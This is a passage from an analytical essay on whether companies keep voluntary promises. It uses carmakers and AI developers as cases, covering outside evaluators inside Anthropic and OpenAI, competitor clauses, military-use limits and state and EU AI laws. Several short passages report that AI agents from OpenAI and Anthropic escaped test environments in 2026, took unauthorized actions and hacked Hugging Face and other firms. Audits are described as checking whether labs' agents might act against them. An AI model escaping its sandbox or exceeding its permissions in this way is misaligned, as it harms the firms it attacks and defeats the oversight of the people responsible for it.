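If companies are penalized for a breach only when the press covers it, the chance of being caught, d, was 3/88 here, or about 0.03. The penalty would then have to be 29 times the cost of compliance to make keeping the promise worthwhile. The companies had disclosed their failures to CDP, but disclosure raises d only if somebody reads it, as the two brokers of the braking agreement did every year.

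Compulsory disclosure did not obviously help either. In countries that required environmental reporting, 57 percent of companies achieved their targets and 34 percent let them disappear, compared with 71 and 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that under closer scrutiny, dropping a target may do a company less harm than visibly missing it. They also suggest that companies in the laxer countries may have reported successes less accurately. The countries differ in many other ways, so the gap is not good evidence that disclosure rules backfire, but it does show that the rules need to cover targets companies would rather stop mentioning.

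### Companies that would have complied anyway

A company that intends to keep its promise has little reason to avoid inspection. If such companies volunteer for inspection more often than others, inspected companies will have a better record of keeping promises even if inspection doesn't affect their behavior.

Suppose that half of 100 companies are sincere and keep 90 percent of their promises, while the other half keep 40 percent. Forty of the sincere companies and ten of the others accept an audit that has no effect on their behavior. The audited group keeps (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4)/50, or 80 percent, of its promises, and the unaudited group keeps 50 percent. A careless reader would credit the audit with the 30-point difference, which comes entirely from more of the sincere companies accepting it.

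Some studies handle this problem better than others. King and Lenox measured how polluting companies were when they joined, and also compared each company with itself over time. The ISO 14001 study separates who adopted the standard from what happened afterward. Darnall and Sides could be only as careful as the evaluations they pooled. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their success rate with results for companies without targets, and they acknowledge that companies with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others in the survey. Their 61 percent therefore measures how often such companies met targets, not whether setting one made them cut emissions. Good studies are also scarce. STAP (2020), which advises the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, found only 37 that tried to measure what certification programs achieve.

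Selection matters more to a lawmaker considering compulsory audits than to a customer choosing between companies. The lawmaker needs to know the effect of the audit itself, which is zero in the example, so requiring audits would leave the overall rate at 65 percent. The customer can use the 30-point gap between audited and unaudited companies, because a company's willingness to be audited is evidence of its reliability. It stops being evidence once audits are compulsory, or so widely expected that refusing one looks bad.

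### A ladder of checks

| Rung | What outsiders get | Automation example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company's own statement | Tesla's 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles | The company picks the definition |
| Public count | Comparable figures that anyone can look up | Waymo's driverless rides in California's regulator data | Nobody sees what the count omits |
| Audit | A limited look at internal evidence | METR's review of four AI companies in early 2026 | The auditor leaves |
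| Resident inspector | Continuing access from inside | METR's staff at Anthropic | The company can limit access and publication |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of an outside audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment covered one month and examined how far the companies' own AI agents might act against them.

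An audit can also test whether a company's published argument holds up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on models automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. In its updated review, METR anticipated changes to that section and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. Such reviews give a company a reason to correct what it tells the public.

More intrusive checks are not always better. Public counts of the percentage of cars covered were enough to show that the carmakers had kept their braking pledge, and sending inspectors into their design offices would have added expense and little else. Checking promises about how a company trains its models requires more access, because the evidence is inside the company.

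### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the access of an employee, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Part of the evaluators' job would be to verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage that SE Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

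Anthropic announced the arrangement a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Within a scope agreed with each group |
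| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each group independently |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
| Delay | No such right reported | OpenAI can request one |

The material Anthropic may redact includes customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This lets readers know when something important is missing. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

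OpenAI's terms give it more discretion over what to disclose and when. "Confidential information" could describe almost anything inside an AI company. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a customer could use a model for two months before learning about a weakness in it.

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on November 5. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

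The work exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but nobody without access to the private version could have known how close the estimate was to two.

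However, Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's report and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Its right to redact was much broader than the categories it had described three weeks earlier. The work began in August, so older terms may have governed it, and the next report will be a better test of the October terms.

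Earlier redactions had mattered less. METR (2025) judged Anthropic's cuts to a report on sabotage risks justified on balance. In its early 2026 review of four companies, METR said that, with exceptions it noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. The most likely explanation for the change is that the later redactions concerned how quickly a company improves its models, and by what means. That information is close to a company's most valuable secret, and it is also what outsiders need to check a promise about pace.

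We can split d into three parts: the chance that an inspector sees evidence of a breach, the chance that the inspector recognizes it, and the chance that the public hears about it. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, d is about 0.65. If redactions or delays cut the last figure to 0.4, d falls to 0.29, even though the inspector has learned just as much. In the invented example of the night-driving promise, the company would comply only if d was above 0.5 with legal penalties, or above 0.8 without them.

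Before Anthropic published its terms, SE Gyges argued that METR could not meaningfully check the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research center that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges also argued that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

The charge about independence is partly fair, but METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It also published a finding that made Anthropic's August statement look too reassuring, and told readers how much Anthropic had cut. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss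 those examiners. Evaluators who can lose their access have a reason to be selective about which disputes they raise, and the company will be most tempted to end the arrangement when they have found something serious.

### Why a pause is hard to see

Outsiders can check a carmaker's claim that it has fitted automatic brakes. Millions of people own the cars, and anyone can buy one and drive it at a target. If the carmaker said every car had the brakes but one in five did not, someone who checked 20 at random would find at least one without them about 99 percent of the time (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). The carmaker cannot choose which cars are checked, and the check works just as well three years later.

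A pause in training produces nothing that outsiders can buy or test. The company still needs its computers to serve customers and run smaller experiments, so even someone watching a data center's electricity use might notice no change. Random checks do not work well either, because a company that wanted to cheat could choose where to do it, including on rented computers. An inspector who saw 90 percent of the company's machines might have no chance of finding the forbidden run. Proving that a company kept a pause therefore requires accounting for all its computing, while a record of one training run is enough to prove that it broke the pause.

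The terms are also loose enough that a company can call a large run an experiment, or say that a model belongs to the current generation rather than the next. The original starting date usually exists only in the company's internal plans, as with Anthropic's November delay. A late product launch does not prove that the company delayed the start, since products are late for many reasons.

Resident evaluators could avoid much of this problem. METR has already studied data on the computing Anthropic uses for training, and the same kind of data could show whether the company starts pretraining its next frontier model before January 2027. The public probably would not see the records, because Anthropic treats computing and training information as commercially sensitive. But METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions in November. Anthropic and METR could agree now that METR will publish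 a yes-or-no answer on whether the run began before January 1, along with the date Anthropic had originally planned to begin.

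## What competition and cost do to a promise

Inspectors can make outsiders more likely to discover a breach, but they cannot stop a promise from becoming more expensive to keep. Rivals can raise that cost, C in the inequality C < d(R + L), long after the company has made the promise.

### Two companies that would both rather wait

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to pause training a more capable model until their safeguards are ready. The invented payoffs below are in billions of dollars, with A's first.

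| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| A trains | 13, 2 | 6, 6 |

Each company gets 10 if both pause and 6 if both train, so both prefer a joint pause. But whatever B does, A does better by training. If B pauses, A gets 13 instead of 10, and if B trains, A gets 6 instead of 2. B is in the same position, so both train and end up with 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

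Suppose company A loses 3 by keeping its promise to pause training while company B also pauses, and 4 once B trains. If A breaks the promise, it faces no legal penalty but has a 70 percent chance of being exposed and losing 5 in reputation, for an expected loss of 3.5. That is more than 3 but less than 4, so A pauses as long as B does and starts training when B starts. A's good record up to that point is weak evidence of what it will do under more pressure.

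The outcome changes if each company promises to pause only while the other does. Once A trains, B does better by training too, so B's threat to respond is credible. If B is certain to notice in time, A gets 6 by training and 10 by pausing, so the joint pause holds even if neither company cares about its reputation.

If p is the chance that B finds out in time to respond, training is worth 6p + 13(1 − p), or 13 − 7p, to A. That is less than 10 only if p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Training runs are hard for outsiders to see, so p could easily be lower than that under a conditional pledge without inspection.

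False alarms also make pausing less attractive. Let f be the probability that B wrongly concludes A is training. When that happens, B starts training and A follows, so pausing is worth only 10 − 4f to A. With p at 0.6, training is worth 8.8, so A should pause only if f is below 0.3. Inspectors therefore need to be able to confirm that a company is keeping its promise, as well as detect violations.

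Conditional pledges have two further weaknesses. If both companies are already training, neither has a reason to stop first. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. If a company has five rivals and each independently keeps its word 90 percent of the time, all five keep it only 59 percent of the time (0.9^5).

### What the competitor clauses say

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence, but the document goes on to list conditions that make the competitor clause much less permissive than the sentence alone suggests.

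The framework requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. OpenAI must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But the framework is broader than the summary because it also applies when a rival only develops such a system, which outsiders would have more trouble confirming than a release.

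Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, contains no general duty to delay a model, but an appendix requires delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress (roughly a doubling) that plausibly results from automated research.

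| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Its usual rules apply | It must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Its usual rules apply | It must match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| The race is close and one rival is careless | It may lower its safeguards, subject to the conditions | It has no duty to delay |
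| Nobody can tell what rivals are doing | Its usual rules apply | It uses its best judgment |

Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to match any rival's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. Anthropic does not have to delay a model to do this.

OpenAI's clause is stronger on paper than Anthropic's, because it still binds OpenAI when the company is uncertain about its rivals. Anthropic's duties require "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so they usually won't apply under the same uncertainty. Anthropic has promised least for a close race, which Amodei himself describes as the normal situation. The policy does say Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

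The appendix may soon matter because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the policy's figure. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy's figure applies to capabilities overall.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using its clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, so a careless release elsewhere could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate. Anthropic's rules are stricter. If it judges the industry's risks to be high and relies partly on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, it must publish the comparison and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees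 the company must both approve.

OpenAI's clause may no longer apply. The company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers legal requirements, says that OpenAI will continue to "use and evolve" it.

### Whether stopping alone achieves anything

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In an interview quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

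This argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help making a weapon will use whichever capable model is least protected, so one company's restraint achieves little while a careless rival offers the same ability. But each company's models add their own risk of accidents. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 percent, and it falls to 7.8 percent if one company stops and the others do not speed up. Anthropic could reply that its safety research lowers everyone's risk by more than that. But the incidents that led to the pauses of summer 2026 involved the companies' own models taking unauthorized actions, which a rival's carelessness does not excuse.

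Critics of competitor clauses worry that each company will cite the other. OpenAI's conditions partly prevent this, since two companies can't each be more protective than the other. But there is no agreed scale of protection, so each could sincerely believe it is the more protective one. Both could also cite a third company. If they score 80 on some scale and the third scores 30, both could drop to 31 and still be more protective than it. OpenAI would also have to find that its own drop did not meaningfully increase overall risk, but several companies could each make that finding and together increase the risk a good deal.

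A competitor clause is still more honest than an unconditional pledge that the company would abandon under pressure, because people relying on the clause can see in advance that they also depend on the company's least careful rival.

### The retreat from military bans

Limits on military use are a good test of whether companies keep promises that cost them money, because defense contracts are large and a government turned down by one company can usually go to another. Several leading AI companies relaxed such limits between 2024 and 2026. The account here of the changes at OpenAI, Meta and Google follows common reporting, so the exact terms are worth checking in the companies' own policies.

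| Company | Earlier limit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses | Dropped those words in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| Meta | Terms for its Llama models banned military uses | Made an exception for U.S. defense agencies and contractors in November 2024 |
| Google | Pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed the pledge in February 2025 |
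| Anthropic | Restricted what the Pentagon could do with its models | Agreed during talks that began in fall 2025 to drop most restrictions, but not two |

Google's and Meta's limits are graded "revised" because both companies announced the change. OpenAI's is closer to "lapsed" because the company presented its new policy as a clarification and reporters noticed the missing words.

Google cited global competition for leadership in AI as part of the reason for its decision. The timing supports that explanation, since three companies with different leaders made similar changes within about 13 months. But the companies also had a customer that wanted to buy more, and even a company with no rivals might relax a ban for enough money. Rivals add pressure because a company that refuses a contract may lose the revenue without preventing the use it objects to.

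### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic faced the largest known penalty for keeping such a limit. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept only those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

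Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

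The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, but the penalties put much more at risk. In estimates made for a lawsuit, where it had reason to stress the harm, the company said it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. A preliminary injunction in March limited the immediate damage, but Hegseth had already made his threats when Amodei refused.

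The courts have since disagreed about the government's response:

| 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the president's order, the contractor ban and the designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law |
| August 27 | District court | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
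| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the parallel designation, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also ruled that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

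Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the request (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

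The two rulings differ on what a company risks by keeping such a promise. Under Lin's ruling, a company that refuses a contract term can lose the contract, but the government can't punish it more widely for defending the refusal in public. The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves a company exposed to formal designation as a security risk. In its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. If that decision stands, C will be higher for the next company that considers refusing.

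The grade for Anthropic's two limits is "kept", but it covers only what Anthropic agreed to. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not technically enforce the terms, so the grade does not rule out that someone used Claude for a prohibited purpose. The limits may also have been less absolute than they sounded. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the military could call to request an exception to one of them.

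Anthropic's policy dropping its duty to pause took effect on February 24, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. According to Firstpost, an unnamed source told reporters that the timing was unrelated to the dispute. The company abandoned one expensive limit and defended another in the same week, under the same leaders. "Others will do it anyway" was a good argument against both limits, since Hegseth had said that he had other vendors, but Anthropic accepted it only for the pause.

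One likely reason is that a pause puts a company further behind as rivals advance, while losing a customer does more limited harm. Another is that the Pentagon's demand was public, so everyone would have known if Anthropic had given in, whereas outsiders can hardly tell whether a company should have paused. Anthropic's leaders may also have cared more about the military limits. The public record does not show how much each reason mattered.

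### Other reasons promises break

Competition is a convenient excuse for breaking a promise, so other explanations need checking too. New management is the easiest to check. Google kept the same chief executive between making its weapons pledge and removing it, as did Anthropic with its pause pledge, so a new chief executive explains neither reversal. New management may better explain what happened to OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment research. OpenAI replaced most of its board that November, after making the promise and before dissolving the team doing the research, although Sam Altman returned as chief executive after a brief removal.

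Lack of money explains GM's exit from robotaxis better than it explains any of the military reversals, since Google was not short of cash in 2025. But GM cited both money and competition, and the two are hard to separate because a rival's progress can make further spending look hopeless.

Technical failure explains most of the missed vehicle timetables, but competition probably contributed by encouraging companies to announce early dates because their rivals had. Competition makes a timetable less reliable from the moment the company picks the date, but it weakens a limit later, when keeping the limit means falling behind.

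The hardest explanation to test is that the company never meant the promise. One useful sign is whether it carried out the parts that cost little. Publishing a safety framework costs an AI company little and gives its rivals no advantage, so competition is a poor excuse for Mistral's failure to publish the one it promised in Seoul. Anthropic put expensive safeguards in place under its policy in May 2025, which is evidence that it meant the policy at the time. OpenAI reportedly refused its alignment team's requests for computing power. It may never have intended to provide it, or it may have intended to but given it to product teams instead. Internal records of who received the computing power, and when, could help show which happened.

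Someone deciding how to respond to a broken promise needs to know why the company broke it. Switching to a competitor may solve the problem if the company was insincere or badly run, but if competition was the cause, the competitor faces the same pressure. A customer who left Google in February 2025 because it dropped its weapons pledge would have found that OpenAI and Meta had already loosened their own limits.

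## What laws, permits and contracts add

Competition can make a company's promise too expensive to keep, but a law can bind its rivals too. In the invented example of two AI companies deciding whether to pause or train, a regulator could fine any company that trains. If the expected fine is more than $3 billion, a company does better to pause when its rival pauses. Above $4 billion, it does better to pause even if its rival trains, so neither company has to trust the other.

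The threat of a law that carries a penalty, L in the inequality C < d(R + L), can get companies to promise things they otherwise wouldn't. Once in force, a law can punish a company for breaking a promise it wrote itself, or it can impose the duty directly, so that the promise hardly matters. American AI laws mostly enforce companies' own written commitments, so it matters how easily a company can rewrite those commitments.

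### Promises made under threat

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to head off a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) note in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that consumers who want a law must bear the cost of organizing for it. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to them and organizing would cost 30. If companies voluntarily provide slightly more than 70 of that value, the law would add less than 30, so consumers would not campaign for it. If organizing cost 80, companies would need to provide only slightly more than 20.

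One test of the theory compared releases of toxic chemicals with membership in conservation groups, used as a measure of the threat of regulation. A growing threat led companies to cut their releases. The measure is imperfect, because customers and employees in places with many conservationists may press companies directly, even when no regulation is threatened.

If the theory is right, companies will promise less when the threat of regulation recedes. Anthropic cited the political turn against regulation as one reason for revising its pause pledge. This fits the theory, although competition would also explain the revision.

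When a government obtains a promise from companies, it can be a sign that no law is coming. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may use such agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out a tax. The White House commitments of 2023 could be read as a sign that a law was coming or that none was, since Congress was discussing AI laws at the time but had not passed one.

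It is easier to get a company to make a promise than to keep it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that committed to regulate themselves improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do so.

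These results are consistent with the theory of preemption, because Maxwell and colleagues studied how the prospect of a new law affects pollution, while Short and Toffel studied what happens after a facility makes a commitment under existing law. A facility that commits only when a regulator threatens it may want to end the pressure as cheaply as possible. Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence, and a legal scholar quoted in Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* says plenty of data show that "big sticks lead to better compliance".

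A useful question about a new promise is whether anyone was already inspecting the company when it made the promise. A pledge deserves much less trust if a company with a bad record makes it just before a legislative hearing.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

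New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul had sought changes because she thought the first version lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

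The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of their own policies. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, as one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The European terms below are given as they are commonly described, and anyone relying on a particular clause should check the official text.

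| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | The same, described "in detail" | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the code adds a framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines by type of harm |
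| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can enforce it | State attorney general only | State attorney general; no private suits | European Commission |
| Can the company rewrite its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, if it tells the Commission, but the Act's duties stay |

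Under both state laws, a company can weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. The 30 days run from the change, so a company may follow a new rule for up to a month before the public learns of it. The company must justify the change, but neither law sets a standard for the justification or a minimum level of safety. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic replaced its duty to pause.

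That duty may not have been legally enforceable anyway, because a company can keep its legally required framework separate from its better-known policy. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework as well as its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader counting on the law to enforce a particular sentence should first check whether the legally required document contains or adopts it.

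Vague wording also protects a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. According to press reports, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Whoever was right, OpenAI had written the framework and could clarify it in whichever direction it liked. A company that promises more in its framework also gives the attorney general more to enforce, so the law gives companies a slight incentive to promise less.

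The fines are small for companies of this size. A company would need to commit 4,000 violations at California's maximum for its fines to reach the $4 billion in the example of the two racing companies. New York lawmakers originally set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Europe's maximum of 3 percent of yearly sales is much heavier, but even a company certain to pay it would owe as much as $4 billion only if those sales exceeded $133 billion.

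SB 53 probably does more by raising d, the chance of discovery, than by raising L. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A company that redacts a required document must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. New York's law has the same redaction rule but omits whistleblower protections and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

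One part of SB 53 replaces a voluntary promise with a legal requirement instead of enforcing the promise. The White House commitment to publish model reports had no deadline, which let Google delay its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report, including summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others. The law exempts giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but Google would have had trouble using that exemption for a product that anyone could use for free.

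California's incident-reporting rule is narrow. A break-in by an AI agent, like the one at Hugging Face in 2026, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. If a company lost control of an agent and the agent hacked another firm, the company might therefore not have to report the incident to California.

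Neither state requires a safety permit for an AI model. New York comes closest, since a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model there, but the statement lists owners and contact details and does not address whether the model is safe. A permit gives a regulator much more power. California's DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars and took Waymo's off the freeways by changing their permits, without first having to win a fine in court.

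A bill from May 2026, New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), would require the state to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. Under another New York State Senate bill, developers would hire outside verifiers to check whether they follow their frameworks. The first bill would do more to prevent a company from escaping a promise by weakening it.

### Europe's first test

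In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these accidents themselves. By mid-October the EU's AI Office was looking into them, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the AI Act's rules. In early December the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Opening an investigation would not establish that either company broke the law.

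Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that they fall under its exemption for research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A test of an unreleased model's hacking skills seems to fit that description.

The first main reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the systems the agents broke into were real. This reply is weaker than it first appears, because the Act seems to be written for planned trials and nobody planned these break-ins. The second is that the duty to reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life, including its development. This is more persuasive for a model that the company went on to sell than for one it never released.

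If the exemption applies, the strongest AI law now in force barely regulates how any company handles models before release. The accidents of 2026 happened at that stage, and it is also when a promise to pause would apply. Until the Commission or a court decides whether the exemption applies, someone relying on such a promise should not count on European fines to enforce it.

### When the statement itself is illegal

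A company can also be penalized for what it said, whatever it later did. Under American consumer law, a claim is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, and regulators usually do not have to prove intent to mislead. Investors suing for securities fraud have to prove much more. They must show that the statement was false and important, that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was, and that they lost money as a result.

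In both kinds of case, a company can argue that its statement was only vague optimism, a defense that helped Tesla against investors. This defense works less well for a product name, because customers can easily take the name as a description of the product.

In July 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the cars needed a driver's constant attention. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay alert. An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found the marketing misleading, and the DMV adopted that finding in December. This account follows common reporting, so the exact terms of the orders are worth checking.

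The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV held off on suspending the manufacturing license and gave Tesla time to fix its marketing before suspending its sales license. By then Tesla was calling the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it dropped the suspension.

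The threatened penalty, a month without sales in California, would have cost Tesla far more than a typical fine. The advertisements were public, so they were easy to discover. Yet more than three and a half years passed between the accusation and the final correction, and Tesla sold cars throughout. Tesla eventually changed the wording to describe the car more accurately, but customers still did not get the car that the old name implied.

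The DMV's case, like the California buyers' suit over Tesla's hardware claim, concerned cars already on sale rather than a prediction. SB 53 applies the same distinction to AI safety. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule covers "we completed the tests our policy requires" better than "we will always put safety first". A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objects that companies will respond by saying less about catastrophic risk. That danger is real for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but smaller for frameworks and model reports, which the law requires companies to publish.

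### The dockworkers' contract

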